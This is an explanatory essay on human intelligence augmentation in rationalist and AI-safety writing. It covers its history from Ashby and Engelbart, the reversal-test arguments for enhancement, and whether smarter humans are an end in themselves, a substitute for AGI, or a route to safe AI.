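# Human intelligence augmentation in AI safety and rationalist thought: an end in itself or a route to AI

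## What intelligence augmentation means and where the debate began

Intelligence augmentation is any method that makes people better at solving problems where thinking is the bottleneck. Many writers call it "intelligence amplification", or IA, or HIA for the human kind. The methods range from better notation and schooling to embryo selection, brain implants and simulating a whole brain on a computer. Much of the current discussion is among people who worry about advanced AI, particularly on LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalist" community. This community is a loose movement interested in clear reasoning and the long-run future of humanity. LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* page collects posts spanning about seventeen years.

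These writers disagree mostly about the purpose of augmentation. Greater intelligence may be valuable for its own sake, or for what smarter people would do about intelligent machines. The effort to produce such people might also make those machines arrive sooner.

### Intelligence and the IQ scale

The fullest definitions come from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic methods who posts as TsviBT. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT defines augmentation to include both raising the intelligence of a living person and bringing about future people who are smarter than they would otherwise have been. The second part is needed to cover choosing a child's genome, which doesn't make anyone already alive smarter.

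"Intelligence" here means the ability to solve problems that depend on cognition rather than strength, stamina or money. It includes mathematics and engineering, but also wisdom, judgement, philosophical ability, creativity, memory, taste, performance under stress, and even empathy and political charisma. It excludes kindness, agreeableness, determination, conscientiousness and emotional regulation. Including empathy but not kindness is a little odd, and augmenting intelligence in this sense does not necessarily make someone a better person.

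In practice the proposals aim to raise IQ, because researchers can measure it fairly easily and nobody can reliably raise a trait that can't be measured. TsviBT grants that IQ is far from capturing everything on the list above, and that raising only the measurable traits could distort people somehow. Much of this writing gives wisdom and philosophical insight as the goal but calculates with IQ scores, on the assumption that IQ contributes substantially to the wider abilities.

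Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the normal or "bell" curve, each further SD is rarer than the last by a growing factor:

| SDs above average | IQ | Share of people at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
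| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | about 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | about 1 in a trillion | probably none |

The lower rows are extrapolated, because no test maker can calibrate a test on only eight people worldwide. "7 SD" therefore describes rarity rather than a measured amount of ability.

The shape of the curve explains why many advocates want large gains. If everyone in a group with an ordinary spread of scores gained half an SD, or 7.5 points, people above 160 would become about seven times as common in it. If everyone gained 3 SD, or 45 points, they would become about 5,000 times as common. "Strong" augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius world class.

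TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the most ambitious target, which is to have many people 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean in intelligence. The reasoning appears to be that eight billion people should already include a few at 6 SD, so if people alive today cannot solve a problem in the time available, solving it will require even more intelligent people. That follows only if the obstacle is individual ability, rather than how many people work on the problem or how well they work together.

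The proposed methods fall into seven families:

- Genetic methods select or edit the genome of a future child (reprogenetics), or edit the brain cells of an adult.
- Neural methods connect a brain to a computer, to another brain or to itself through electrodes, or add new neurons.
- Brain emulation scans a brain and runs a simulation of it, which programmers could then speed up or modify.
- Drugs alter the chemistry of the brain one has.
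- Cognitive tools take over part of the thinking, as a text editor, a search engine or an AI assistant does.
- Training teaches habits of thought, such as mathematical proof or catching oneself rationalising.
- Social organisation lets groups think better than their members, as a good research team does.

This grouping dates back to at least 1994, when the online notebook *Intelligence augmentation* put education, machines, drugs and genetic tampering under one heading, with the remark that drugs "don't seem to work (yet)". Thirty years later, TsviBT is at least as skeptical of drugs.

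### From Ashby's amplifier to Vinge's singularity

The phrase goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a mathematically minded British psychiatrist, who had a machine in mind. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from the worry that people had built a civilisation they could not understand. Ashby thought that finding a genius to manage it would not help, since the tests of his day found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He had no hope of breeding more intelligent people either. The Romans may have considered breeding stronger slaves, but the great gain in physical power came when Watt's generation turned from muscle to steam. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of one horsepower and commands a thousand. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would let a person bring an IQ of a million to a problem. The figure is rhetorical, because IQ measures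 a person's place in a population and multiplying it is meaningless. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* gave general readers a simpler comparison, to a bulldozer engine that amplifies its driver's muscles.

Ashby's mechanism rests on the idea that intelligence is appropriate selection. A random process left running long enough will produce every correct answer along with every wrong one, so the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones. A small selection can set off a larger one. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and the secretary who then finds that plumber's number picks it out of 50,000 others, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what a solution must achieve, such as low unemployment and little violent crime, and build a device that keeps trying variations until those conditions hold.

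The obvious objection is that the search could take too long. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, trying every combination would take unimaginably long, even at millions of trials a microsecond. But if the device can settle the components one by one, it needs 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby had some reason to think that social and economic problems often break up this way, but admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question.

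Six years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, adopted Ashby's term and changed its meaning. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) accepted "intelligence amplification" only on the condition that it did not imply trying to raise native intelligence. He wanted to increase the intelligence of a system made up of a person with artifacts, language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methods of work, and the training to use all three. A change in one part leads to changes in the others. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts at the sweep of a stylus. A writer could then put ideas down in any order, rearrange them later, and so keep track of a more complicated argument, which would in turn make new ways of planning the work practical. He applied the same logic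 to his research strategy, seeking the quickest gains first and using them to pursue the next, beginning with tools for computer programmers.

Engelbart also thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limits a given person's intellectual effectiveness. If he was right, the search for people at 7 SD addresses the wrong constraint. TsviBT would answer that the core of human thinking is neither visible nor understood, which makes improvements in method hard to share, test or scale, and that better brains avoid this difficulty. The disagreement remains open, and it divides those who would fund software and institutions from those who would fund biology.

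Engelbart's programme had large practical effects. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, trace its influence to Alan Kay at Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple, and through them to much of modern computing. They also describe augmentation and AI as long-standing competitors for funds and talent. Augmentation research typically had people and machines work together, while AI research tried to give the whole task to the machine.

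The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument that made the second of those projects seem so important. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

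Good opened by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, yet he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Much of the later writing on AI safety starts from Good's work. For instance, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, begins with Good's 1965 definition.

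Good treated close cooperation between people and computers as an intermediate stage, while Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought it could itself produce greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted such intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could come about: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the alternative intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely easier to achieve, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, and building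 on a working mind should be simpler than understanding one and then building it from scratch.

He had hoped that augmentation would also prove safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. Augmented individuals might form a sinister elite. Humans evolved to compete over millions of years, and a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one with a kernel "based on fang and talon". His doubt that a human starting point guarantees good behaviour has remained part of the debate.

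### Four attitudes to smarter humans

The vocabulary has changed since Vinge. Writers now use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They call Good's ultraintelligent machine a superintelligence, which Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. Capabilities research makes AI more powerful rather than safer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

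TsviBT assumes, for the sake of an argument about augmentation, that AGI kills everyone unless researchers have solved alignment, that alignment is extremely difficult, and that capabilities research is always bad because it brings AGI nearer.

People who favour augmentation want it for four reasons. Some see it as an end in itself, because a more intelligent humanity would understand more and live better whatever happens with AI. Others see it as a substitute for superintelligent machines. Smarter people could make the discoveries that AI companies promise, though perhaps more slowly, without anyone having to build a mind that humans might fail to control. A third group sees it as a means to safe AI. TsviBT argues that humans alive now cannot work out how to make an AGI that leads to a humane future, and that the remedy is to create humans who can. A fourth group wants people to become the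 superintelligence themselves. In the best singularity Vinge could imagine, humans would be their own successors.

One person can hold several of these views. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) gives two reasons for working on augmentation: it is good for humanity in general, and it will reduce existential risk from AGI. But events would affect each view differently. If researchers solved alignment next year, there would be no case for augmentation as a means to safe AI, and the case for it as a substitute would be much less urgent, but someone who values intelligence for its own sake would still have the same reason to pursue it. If AGI arrived within five years, children born through genetic methods would be too young to influence it, though they might still benefit from being cleverer. The choice of method also depends on the goal. Genetic selection can produce a brilliant human being,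 but the size of the skull limits the brain too much to make it a good candidate for superintelligence, so people who want to become superintelligent look to interfaces and emulation.

### Two senses of "route to AI"

Augmentation could lead to AI because augmented people may go on to build it. Whether this is the purpose of augmentation or its chief danger depends on which research they join. Those who want smarter humans before AI hope that augmented people will work on alignment. They could work on capabilities instead, which TsviBT considers a serious worry because extra intelligence helps most in research that lacks difficult ideas, and clever people tend to like technical puzzles. He also thinks it is neither feasible nor right to reserve augmentation for people with good intentions, so he assumes that anyone may have it.

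Augmentation could also lead to AI through the technology, even if no augmented person ever worked on AI. Brain emulation is the clearest case. A project that only partly succeeded might still amount to what TsviBT calls "a major AGI advance", because a working fragment of a simulated brain is software, and its owners could copy it, speed it up and run it on more hardware. Augmentation can also attract funding for AI. Good expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would attract large grants for further development. Vinge pointed out that advances in AI often have uses in augmentation, and vice versa, which was one reason he did not propose cutting AI funding.

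The families of methods differ a good deal in how close they are to AI. A polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, shows which genomes tend to go with a higher IQ. It is almost no help to an engineer trying to build a mind, so genetic methods lead to AI mainly through the people they produce. Cognitive tools are much closer to AI, and Ashby's amplifier was itself a problem-solving machine from the start.

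## The case for smarter humans as an end in itself

People who value intelligence for its own sake may be making any of three claims. The intrinsic claim is that understanding and ability make a life better, whatever else comes of them. The empowerment claim is that intelligence helps people get whatever they value. The historical claim is that humanity needs smarter people for a particular job, such as making AI safe. Only the intrinsic claim makes intelligence an end in the strict sense, but many writers move between the three without saying so.

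Two hypothetical cases help to separate these claims. If researchers had already made AI safe, only the historical claim would weaken. If AI could also do all useful thinking, so that nobody needed a clever human to cure a disease or design a bridge, the empowerment claim would weaken too, because people could get most of what they wanted by asking a machine. The intrinsic claim, if true, would be unaffected in both cases.

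### The boy and his sister

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* gives the shortest version of the case. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky starts with two people anyone would help: a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line and a 45-year-old with a debilitating illness. He sees no age at which life and health stop being good, so he would also save or cure someone who was 95 or 150.

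Yudkowsky then applies this reasoning to intelligence. In his example, a nine-year-old boy has an IQ of 120, and lead in his surroundings could gradually lower it to 110. Protecting him is plainly good. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a new technology could gradually raise it to 120 without side effects. If 120 is better than 110, she should have the treatment, and if 110 is better, people should be lowering the IQs of children like her brother. He thinks 120 is obviously better, and that more intelligence is still better at 140, at 180 and beyond the human range, since an upper limit would be a special case and therefore inelegant.

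The comparison between the children is persuasive. Losing ten points may be worse than never gaining them, because the boy is used to the mind he has, but that would only make his sister's gain smaller, not bad. The step from ten points to no limit at all is much weaker. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one scientific theory to another, but it is not clear that it is evidence about what is good. Sleep, for example, is good only up to a point, and a rule about sleep is no worse for including that limit.

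The essay is also less clear than it looks about which claim it supports. Yudkowsky offers the principle that intelligence is precious, but his list of good things contains challenge and learning rather than intelligence itself. The argument clearly doesn't depend on any danger from AI. Yudkowsky still holds the underlying view, although he is now best known for wanting to stop the development of superintelligence. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, says that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

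Others in these circles seem to share the attitude. In a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, H.F. described a future without advanced AI in which humans stay as they are for more than 10,000 years and die within about a century of birth. H.F. asked why people could not simply accept this future, and reported that most effective altruists they had talked to thought it undesirable or less good than it could be. This evidence is informal, and the scenario also rules out life extension and mind uploading, so some of those people may have objected to dying within about a century rather than to staying at the present level of intelligence.

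### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) had turned much the same idea into a general method a year before Yudkowsky's essay. *The Reversal Test* addresses only whether the long-term consequences of enhancing human intelligence would be good on balance. They assume the technology is safe and affordable, and leave open whether some moral rule might forbid its use even if the consequences were good.

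They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable option.

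To check for this bias in the case of intelligence, one takes someone who thinks that raising it would make things worse and asks whether lowering it would make things better. Most people will say no. Write *V*(*x*) for how good things are overall when average intelligence is *x*, and *x*₀ for the present level. The objector now believes that, for a small change *d*,

*V*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *V*(*x*₀) and *V*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *V*(*x*₀).

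The objector is therefore claiming that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Such points are usually rare over a wide range, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one, and the objector owes an explanation. If there is none, Bostrom and Ord conclude that the objection likely comes from status quo bias. Their argument shifts the burden of proof to the objector but doesn't prove that enhancement would be good.

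They consider four explanations an objector might give:

- **Evolutionary adaptation.** Natural selection may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord reply that modern life rewards literacy and abstract reasoning far more than life on the savanna did. Some old costs have also shrunk: food for a large brain is now plentiful, and caesarean sections make a large head less dangerous at birth. Evolution may never have hit on the right combination of mutations, and in any case it favours reproduction rather than welfare.
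- **Transition costs.** The metric system is better than American units, yet switching may cost the United States more than it is worth. Smarter children might need new school curricula, and could be harder for ordinary parents to raise. But a society pays these costs once and keeps the benefits permanently.
- **Risk.** The losses might turn out to be much larger than the gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty runs in both directions. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have foreseen music, science or literature when debating whether to acquire human intelligence. Smarter people might also reduce other risks, such as pandemics.
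- **Person-affecting ethics.** On this view, people have reason to benefit only those who exist already or will exist whatever anyone decides, so there is no general reason to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord point out that existing people could gain too, from enhancement of their own minds or from a more capable younger generation.

The answer on adaptation is the strongest, because it gives specific reasons to doubt that evolution has settled how intelligent humans should be. The answer on risk depends on the size of gains and losses that nobody can estimate well. The *Australopithecus* example is also slightly awkward, since the beneficiaries were a different species. Part of the dispute is whether the tribe would have counted its own replacement as a success. TsviBT has since applied the reversal test to the danger from AI, where the answer depends on further questions of fact.

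### Poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord recognise that people will weigh transition costs and risks by intuition, and that status quo bias can affect those intuitions too. Their double reversal test addresses this with a hypothetical case. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Using the therapy seems clearly right.

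Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover, the therapy will keep working, and everyone will end up smarter than before the accident. It seems absurd to poison the water again just to stay as they are. But doing nothing leads to the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned, so if the result is good in the first case, it should be good in the second.

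The story works because it separates two meanings of the status quo: keeping the present level of intelligence and leaving things alone. At the start, people must act to protect the present level, but by the end the level will rise unless they intervene. Anyone who declines to re-poison the water has already taken account of the new curricula, the unknown risks and all other consequences, and has still judged the higher level acceptable.

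However, some of the absurdity may come from the use of poison. Bostrom and Ord also mention neurosurgery as a way of keeping intelligence down, but that too means deliberately injuring people, which one can refuse to do without having any view about the ideal level of intelligence. They accept that causing an outcome may differ morally from allowing it. They claim only that the expected consequences are nearly the same, and that narrower claim is hard to rebut.

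The tests don't favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so keeping the present height can be justified. To the objection that only the rich could buy enhancement, Bostrom and Ord reply by asking whether slight brain damage among the rich would improve matters. Few people would say so, which puts the burden back on the objector. But Bostrom and Ord concede that this reply fails for someone of average welfare, where equality is at a local optimum because moving the person either up or down increases inequality.

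The most important limitation for strong augmentation appears in a footnote. The test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. It therefore supports a gain of five points much better than the 45-point gains that many advocates want. As a partial remedy, Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the water story many times and asking at which step it would become right to preserve the brain damage. No step stands out, but the later steps involve levels of intelligence that nobody has ever encountered, so intuitions about them are less reliable.

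### What greater ability would add to a life

The reversal test indicates that more intelligence would probably be better, but it doesn't show what is good about it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) tries to explain this. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. The general capacities he considers are healthy lifespan, emotion and cognition, which includes the appreciation of music and humour. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most existing people to become posthuman. He sets aside cost, feasibility and social effects.

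Bostrom's main evidence is that able people seem to want more ability at least as much as others do. To exclude money and fame as motives, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He expects that the most musical prisoners would work at least as hard on their music as the others, although no audience would ever hear it. A little more musical ability does not seem to mean less to a good musician than to a weak one, whereas a hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. If gaining ability stays rewarding up to the top of the human range, it would be odd for it to stop being rewarding exactly there.

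This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Bostrom acknowledges that it rests on anecdote and personal observation, and he notes an alternative explanation, which is that people may have become good at something because they wanted the talent unusually badly. Their continued enthusiasm would then reflect their temperament rather than the talent's value.

He also concedes that capacities may have no basic value of their own. They may be more like health, which normally improves a life but can occasionally ruin one. The intrinsic claim still differs from the empowerment claim, because an ability can be part of a valuable experience as well as a means to it. Money for a ticket only gets a listener into the concert, but hearing how the voices of a fugue fit together, which takes a good ear, is part of the experience. On this reading, the value lies in using the ability, which nobody can do on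 another person's behalf.

TsviBT relies much more on empowerment. His core intuition is that it is good to empower humans "to understand and affect the world more, and to become more themselves", and that intelligence helps them do both. Empowered people can meet their own needs, help their families and societies, and invent more ways to empower one another. He sets out the intuition mainly because his arguments about AI risk build on it, but it doesn't depend on them.

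How much good empowering people does depends on their aims. TsviBT himself lists exceptions, including people who sell cigarettes and leaded petrol. His argument therefore requires that most people's aims be good enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm. It also depends on how many people get the technology, because wide access makes the majority better at restraining those who do harm, while a small group with sole access might escape restraint altogether. This makes the larger part of his case a forecast about human behaviour, though the objection doesn't apply to understanding as an end in itself, which he includes almost in passing.

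### Status, happiness and identity

One common objection is that intelligence is a positional good, something worth having only if others have less of it. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht. One builds a 200-metre yacht, the other builds one of 210 metres, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, takes a similar view of intelligence and asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. Kean Birch concluded in the journal *Bioethics* that if all parents selected for intelligence, their children would be no better off than without selection.

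Birch's conclusion does not follow. If everyone gains, nobody gains an advantage over anyone else, but everyone may be better off, as they are when everyone learns to read. Bostrom and Ord mention cures for disease and solutions to environmental problems, which help people whatever their rank, and the solitary prisoner's music has no positional value. The objection is partly right, though, because exam places and prestigious jobs are positional. Parents might pay a great deal for a few extra points that are worth much less to society, so a person's eagerness to buy enhancement is poor evidence of its value to everyone.

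Holm also argued that intelligence has no general connection with happiness. Bostrom and Ord reply that people value understanding beyond its usefulness, and that some pleasures, such as poetry and humour, require a certain level of intelligence. They offer no data showing that clever people are happier. Their answer is reasonable for those who think a good life contains more than pleasant feelings, but it won't persuade a strict hedonist, who would see improving mood as a more direct way to make life better.

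Bostrom seems to accept part of the point, since he treats emotional capacity as a separate kind of enhancement and says that cognition is worth more to people who can enjoy using it. TsviBT's definition of intelligence leaves out emotional regulation, so augmentation in his sense could easily produce a brilliant and miserable person. Another worry is that a much stronger mind would run out of interesting things to do. LessWrong's *Fun theory* page describes writing on how to avoid this. Bostrom replies that greater ability opens up harder problems and need not spoil simple pleasures, and that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song.

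A philosophical objection is that a large enough improvement would replace the person it was meant to benefit. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who admires the composer Joseph Haydn and thinks Haydn's life was better than his own. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would erase his memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs might cease to exist. Becoming posthuman need not be like that. Bostrom thinks identity is safest if the changes add abilities without removing any, happen gradually, and are freely chosen at each step. It also helps if the person can still use their old abilities, keeps most of their memories, basic desires and relationships, and can fit the change into their life story.

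Bostrom supports this by pointing to children, whose minds change enormously as they grow up. On a generous standard of identity, an adult is the same person as the child they were, and a posthuman could likewise be the same person as the earlier human. On a strict standard neither is the same person, but nobody thinks that growing up is bad for children, so losing identity in this sense can't be so terrible. The weak point is the assumption that becoming posthuman is no more drastic than growing up, which is hard to judge before anyone has done it. Adults also have settled commitments that small children lack, and Bostrom accepts that the change might be bad for a man whose wife firmly wants him to stay human, if he cares about her wishes above all.

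The identity objection applies to an adult who gets a brain implant or whose brain is simulated. Embryo selection determines which child comes to exist rather than transforming an existing person, and it raises questions of consent and eugenics instead. Value drift is a separate problem, since a person's values can change even if their identity doesn't.

### If machines did all the useful thinking

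Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up the harder of the two imaginary situations, in which superintelligence has gone well and humanity is "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort. This goes well beyond the loss of jobs. The Independent quotes his suggestion that parents might slightly harm a child by doing their own parenting, because a machine could do it better. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of study, which would become pointless once an AI could edit knowledge directly into the brain.

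Editing knowledge into a brain is itself a form of augmentation, so that example weakens the case for augmentation less than it seems to. Understanding is still worthwhile even when learning takes no effort. The example weakens the empowerment claim far more, because a person who wants a cure or a house no longer needs to be clever to get one.

In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom lists what could still be good in such a world. The first is pleasure, which requires no great intelligence. The second is what he calls experience texture, which means taking pleasure *in* something, such as beauty or understanding a truth. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball only with a club. Some natural purposes would remain, because people want certain things from one another in person. A couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding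 may be disappointed if the friend has an AI do it, even if the speech is good.

Greater intelligence would enrich contemplation and games in Bostrom's utopia, so a version of the claim that intelligence is worth having for its own sake still holds there. It is less certain that such lives would be meaningful. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must actually produce something of value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

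Yudkowsky rejects the situation. *Amputation of Destiny*, one of his posts on fun theory, criticises the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vast artificial Minds run everything and humans live pleasantly for about four hundred years without becoming any smarter. He complains that the Minds have replaced humans as the main characters. He would keep superintelligences off the humans' "playing field" and let people grow into Minds themselves at a "eudaimonic" rate, meaning one that suits a flourishing life. He values intelligence as a strength that people develop themselves and use on problems with real consequences. He also insists that a life must be worth living for its own sake. The Culture justifies its comfort by doing good works for other civilisations, and he asks what would happen when it ran out of people to rescue.

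This solution has two problems. The first is that people would grow at different rates, as a reader commenting on the post observed, and the quickest might overshadow everyone else much as a Mind would. The second is that a protected field of action may not be real. Udell argues in *David Udell's Shortform* that a finding isn't a pioneering discovery "if the AI had to carefully avoid spoiling it for you". This argument counts against valuing intelligence for the sake of being first or being needed, but not against valuing understanding, since a theorem is just as interesting to grasp if a machine proved it earlier.

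A variant of Bostrom and Ord's question isolates this remaining value. Machines already do all the useful thinking, and someone offers a small benefit, perhaps slightly better weather, if everyone accepts the loss of ten IQ points. No cure or invention would be lost, so anyone who accepts was probably making the empowerment claim all along. But if people would refuse even when the loss was painless and made no one less happy, they value understanding for itself and have a reason to want more of it.

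## Smarter humans instead of superintelligent machines

In 2013 a commenter on LessWrong complained that the forum treated augmentation as a tool for building AI and rarely as an alternative to it. The post under discussion, for example, listed smarter humans as one of several ways to improve the odds of safe AI. The commenter instead imagined a future in which people improve so quickly that no machine overtakes them. This is one form of the substitution view, in which smarter humans take the place of superintelligent machines.

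### Staying ahead of the machines

The commenter assumed that a machine less capable than people poses little risk, and that what counts as "superhuman" depends on how capable people are at the time. If augmentation is the easier problem, human ability will rise faster than machine ability. A machine less capable than its makers cannot improve itself faster than they could improve it, which rules out runaway self-improvement. Investors would prefer augmentation, where each gain helps to produce the next, and research on superhuman AI would stop being worth the money.

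If the most capable people start out ahead of the best machine, and human ability always grows at least as fast as machine ability, they will stay ahead. The question is whether human ability could grow that fast.

Another user replied that the standard should stay fixed, because a machine can start redesigning itself once it understands its own code well enough, however smart people are. This seems right, although much smarter people might be better at noticing the danger and stopping it. The user also thought that existing supercomputers could already run a self-improving program, whereas comparable improvement in humans would need molecular nanotechnology or mind uploading. The commenter replied that they saw no reason why a software problem should be easier than a biological one. That was a fair reply in 2013, but AI has advanced a great deal since then, and nobody has produced a strongly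 augmented person.

Brains also have physical limits that machines lack. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a later LessWrong discussion, a participant whose company works on gene editing said that the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply constrain intelligence, and suspected that even an IQ of 300 would require changes to other human traits. Genetically engineered people also can't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours. The participant considered this a safety advantage, which it probably is, but it would be a serious handicap in a race against AI. The 2013 argument therefore fails unless someone restrains AI development. Later advocates of substitution generally assume a halt to AI development, and some argue that smarter humans would make a halt easier to accept.

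### Abundance without AGI

TsviBT has developed this argument furthest. According to Mother Jones (2026), he is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts anyone alive is.

The public case for AGI is that human ingenuity has given people much of what they want, so a machine with more ingenuity should give them more, including cures, longer lives, cheap housing and better films. In the abundance argument, TsviBT replies that if millions of human geniuses were already producing these things, nobody would need to gamble on AGI, and anyone who wanted it for other reasons would lose their best public justification.

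*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), an essay critical of the whole strategy, gives a very rough estimate suggesting that millions of geniuses could be created. If one enhanced child costs $100,000, about the present price of in-vitro fertilisation plus surrogacy, then a trillion dollars a year, the order of magnitude of spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million children, about as many as are born in China each year. If each had an IQ of 175, one year's births would outnumber everyone now alive at that level by more than 4,000 to one. According to the essay, millions of people no cleverer than the cleverest in history would change the world almost as much as superintelligence would.

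The estimate leaves out twenty years of food and schooling, and it assumes artificial wombs and mass production of human eggs, neither of which exists yet. According to the essay, the whole process would take at least 40 to 50 years. Still, the number of geniuses TsviBT imagines does not seem absurd in principle.

A shortage of geniuses may have little to do with why companies are building AGI. In *New cause area*, TsviBT proposed augmentation as a cause for effective altruists and said it could show that there was no need to risk everything on AGI. One reader doubted that this would matter, arguing that people build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive much sooner than brilliant humans and to be cheaper and easier to control.

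TsviBT admitted he was unsure about the motives and made his claim more specific. A single company can always excuse itself by saying a rival would carry on. But if governments proposed a strong global ban, people would object that AI might cure cancer, and the abundance argument is meant to answer that objection. This role is more plausible, because the argument could influence voters and legislators even if it did not persuade AI companies.

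In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives reasons to think the companies would indeed be unmoved. He believes they want AGI because it could replace workers one for one. Labour costs make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so even a fraction of them would be worth trillions. Governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage, and every participant wants power. Human geniuses would satisfy these wishes poorly, because a company can't own them as it owns a data centre. They expect a salary and may leave for a competitor.

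TsviBT adds that a richer society would be better able to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties. His evidence is that growing wealth over the past few centuries came with longer lives, less war and more liberty. But the same growth paid for the AI industry, so the trend is weak evidence that an even richer society would choose not to build AGI.

Another problem is that geniuses can remove the motive for AGI only once they are delivering the cures. Until then, augmentation offers only the prospect of them. *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, a funding proposal, lists a vision of thriving without AGI as a secondary benefit. The main hoped-for benefit is that smarter people will solve alignment. Few advocates seem to hold the substitution view on its own. But TsviBT has grown so pessimistic about alignment that he is unsure whether augmented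 people would help more by solving it or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

### Better tools for the people we have

Aguirre also thinks humanity should not build superintelligence and would lose surprisingly little by refraining. Unlike TsviBT, he wants the extra thinking to come from "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He argues that governments should encourage such tools and keep companies from building AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

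One of his examples is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023. Researchers with such tools could make great progress in medicine. Aguirre thinks AI can bring out the genius of millions of humans, so he sees no need for a million digital geniuses. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls this a real drawback. But people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, and they may not get a second chance if they rush.

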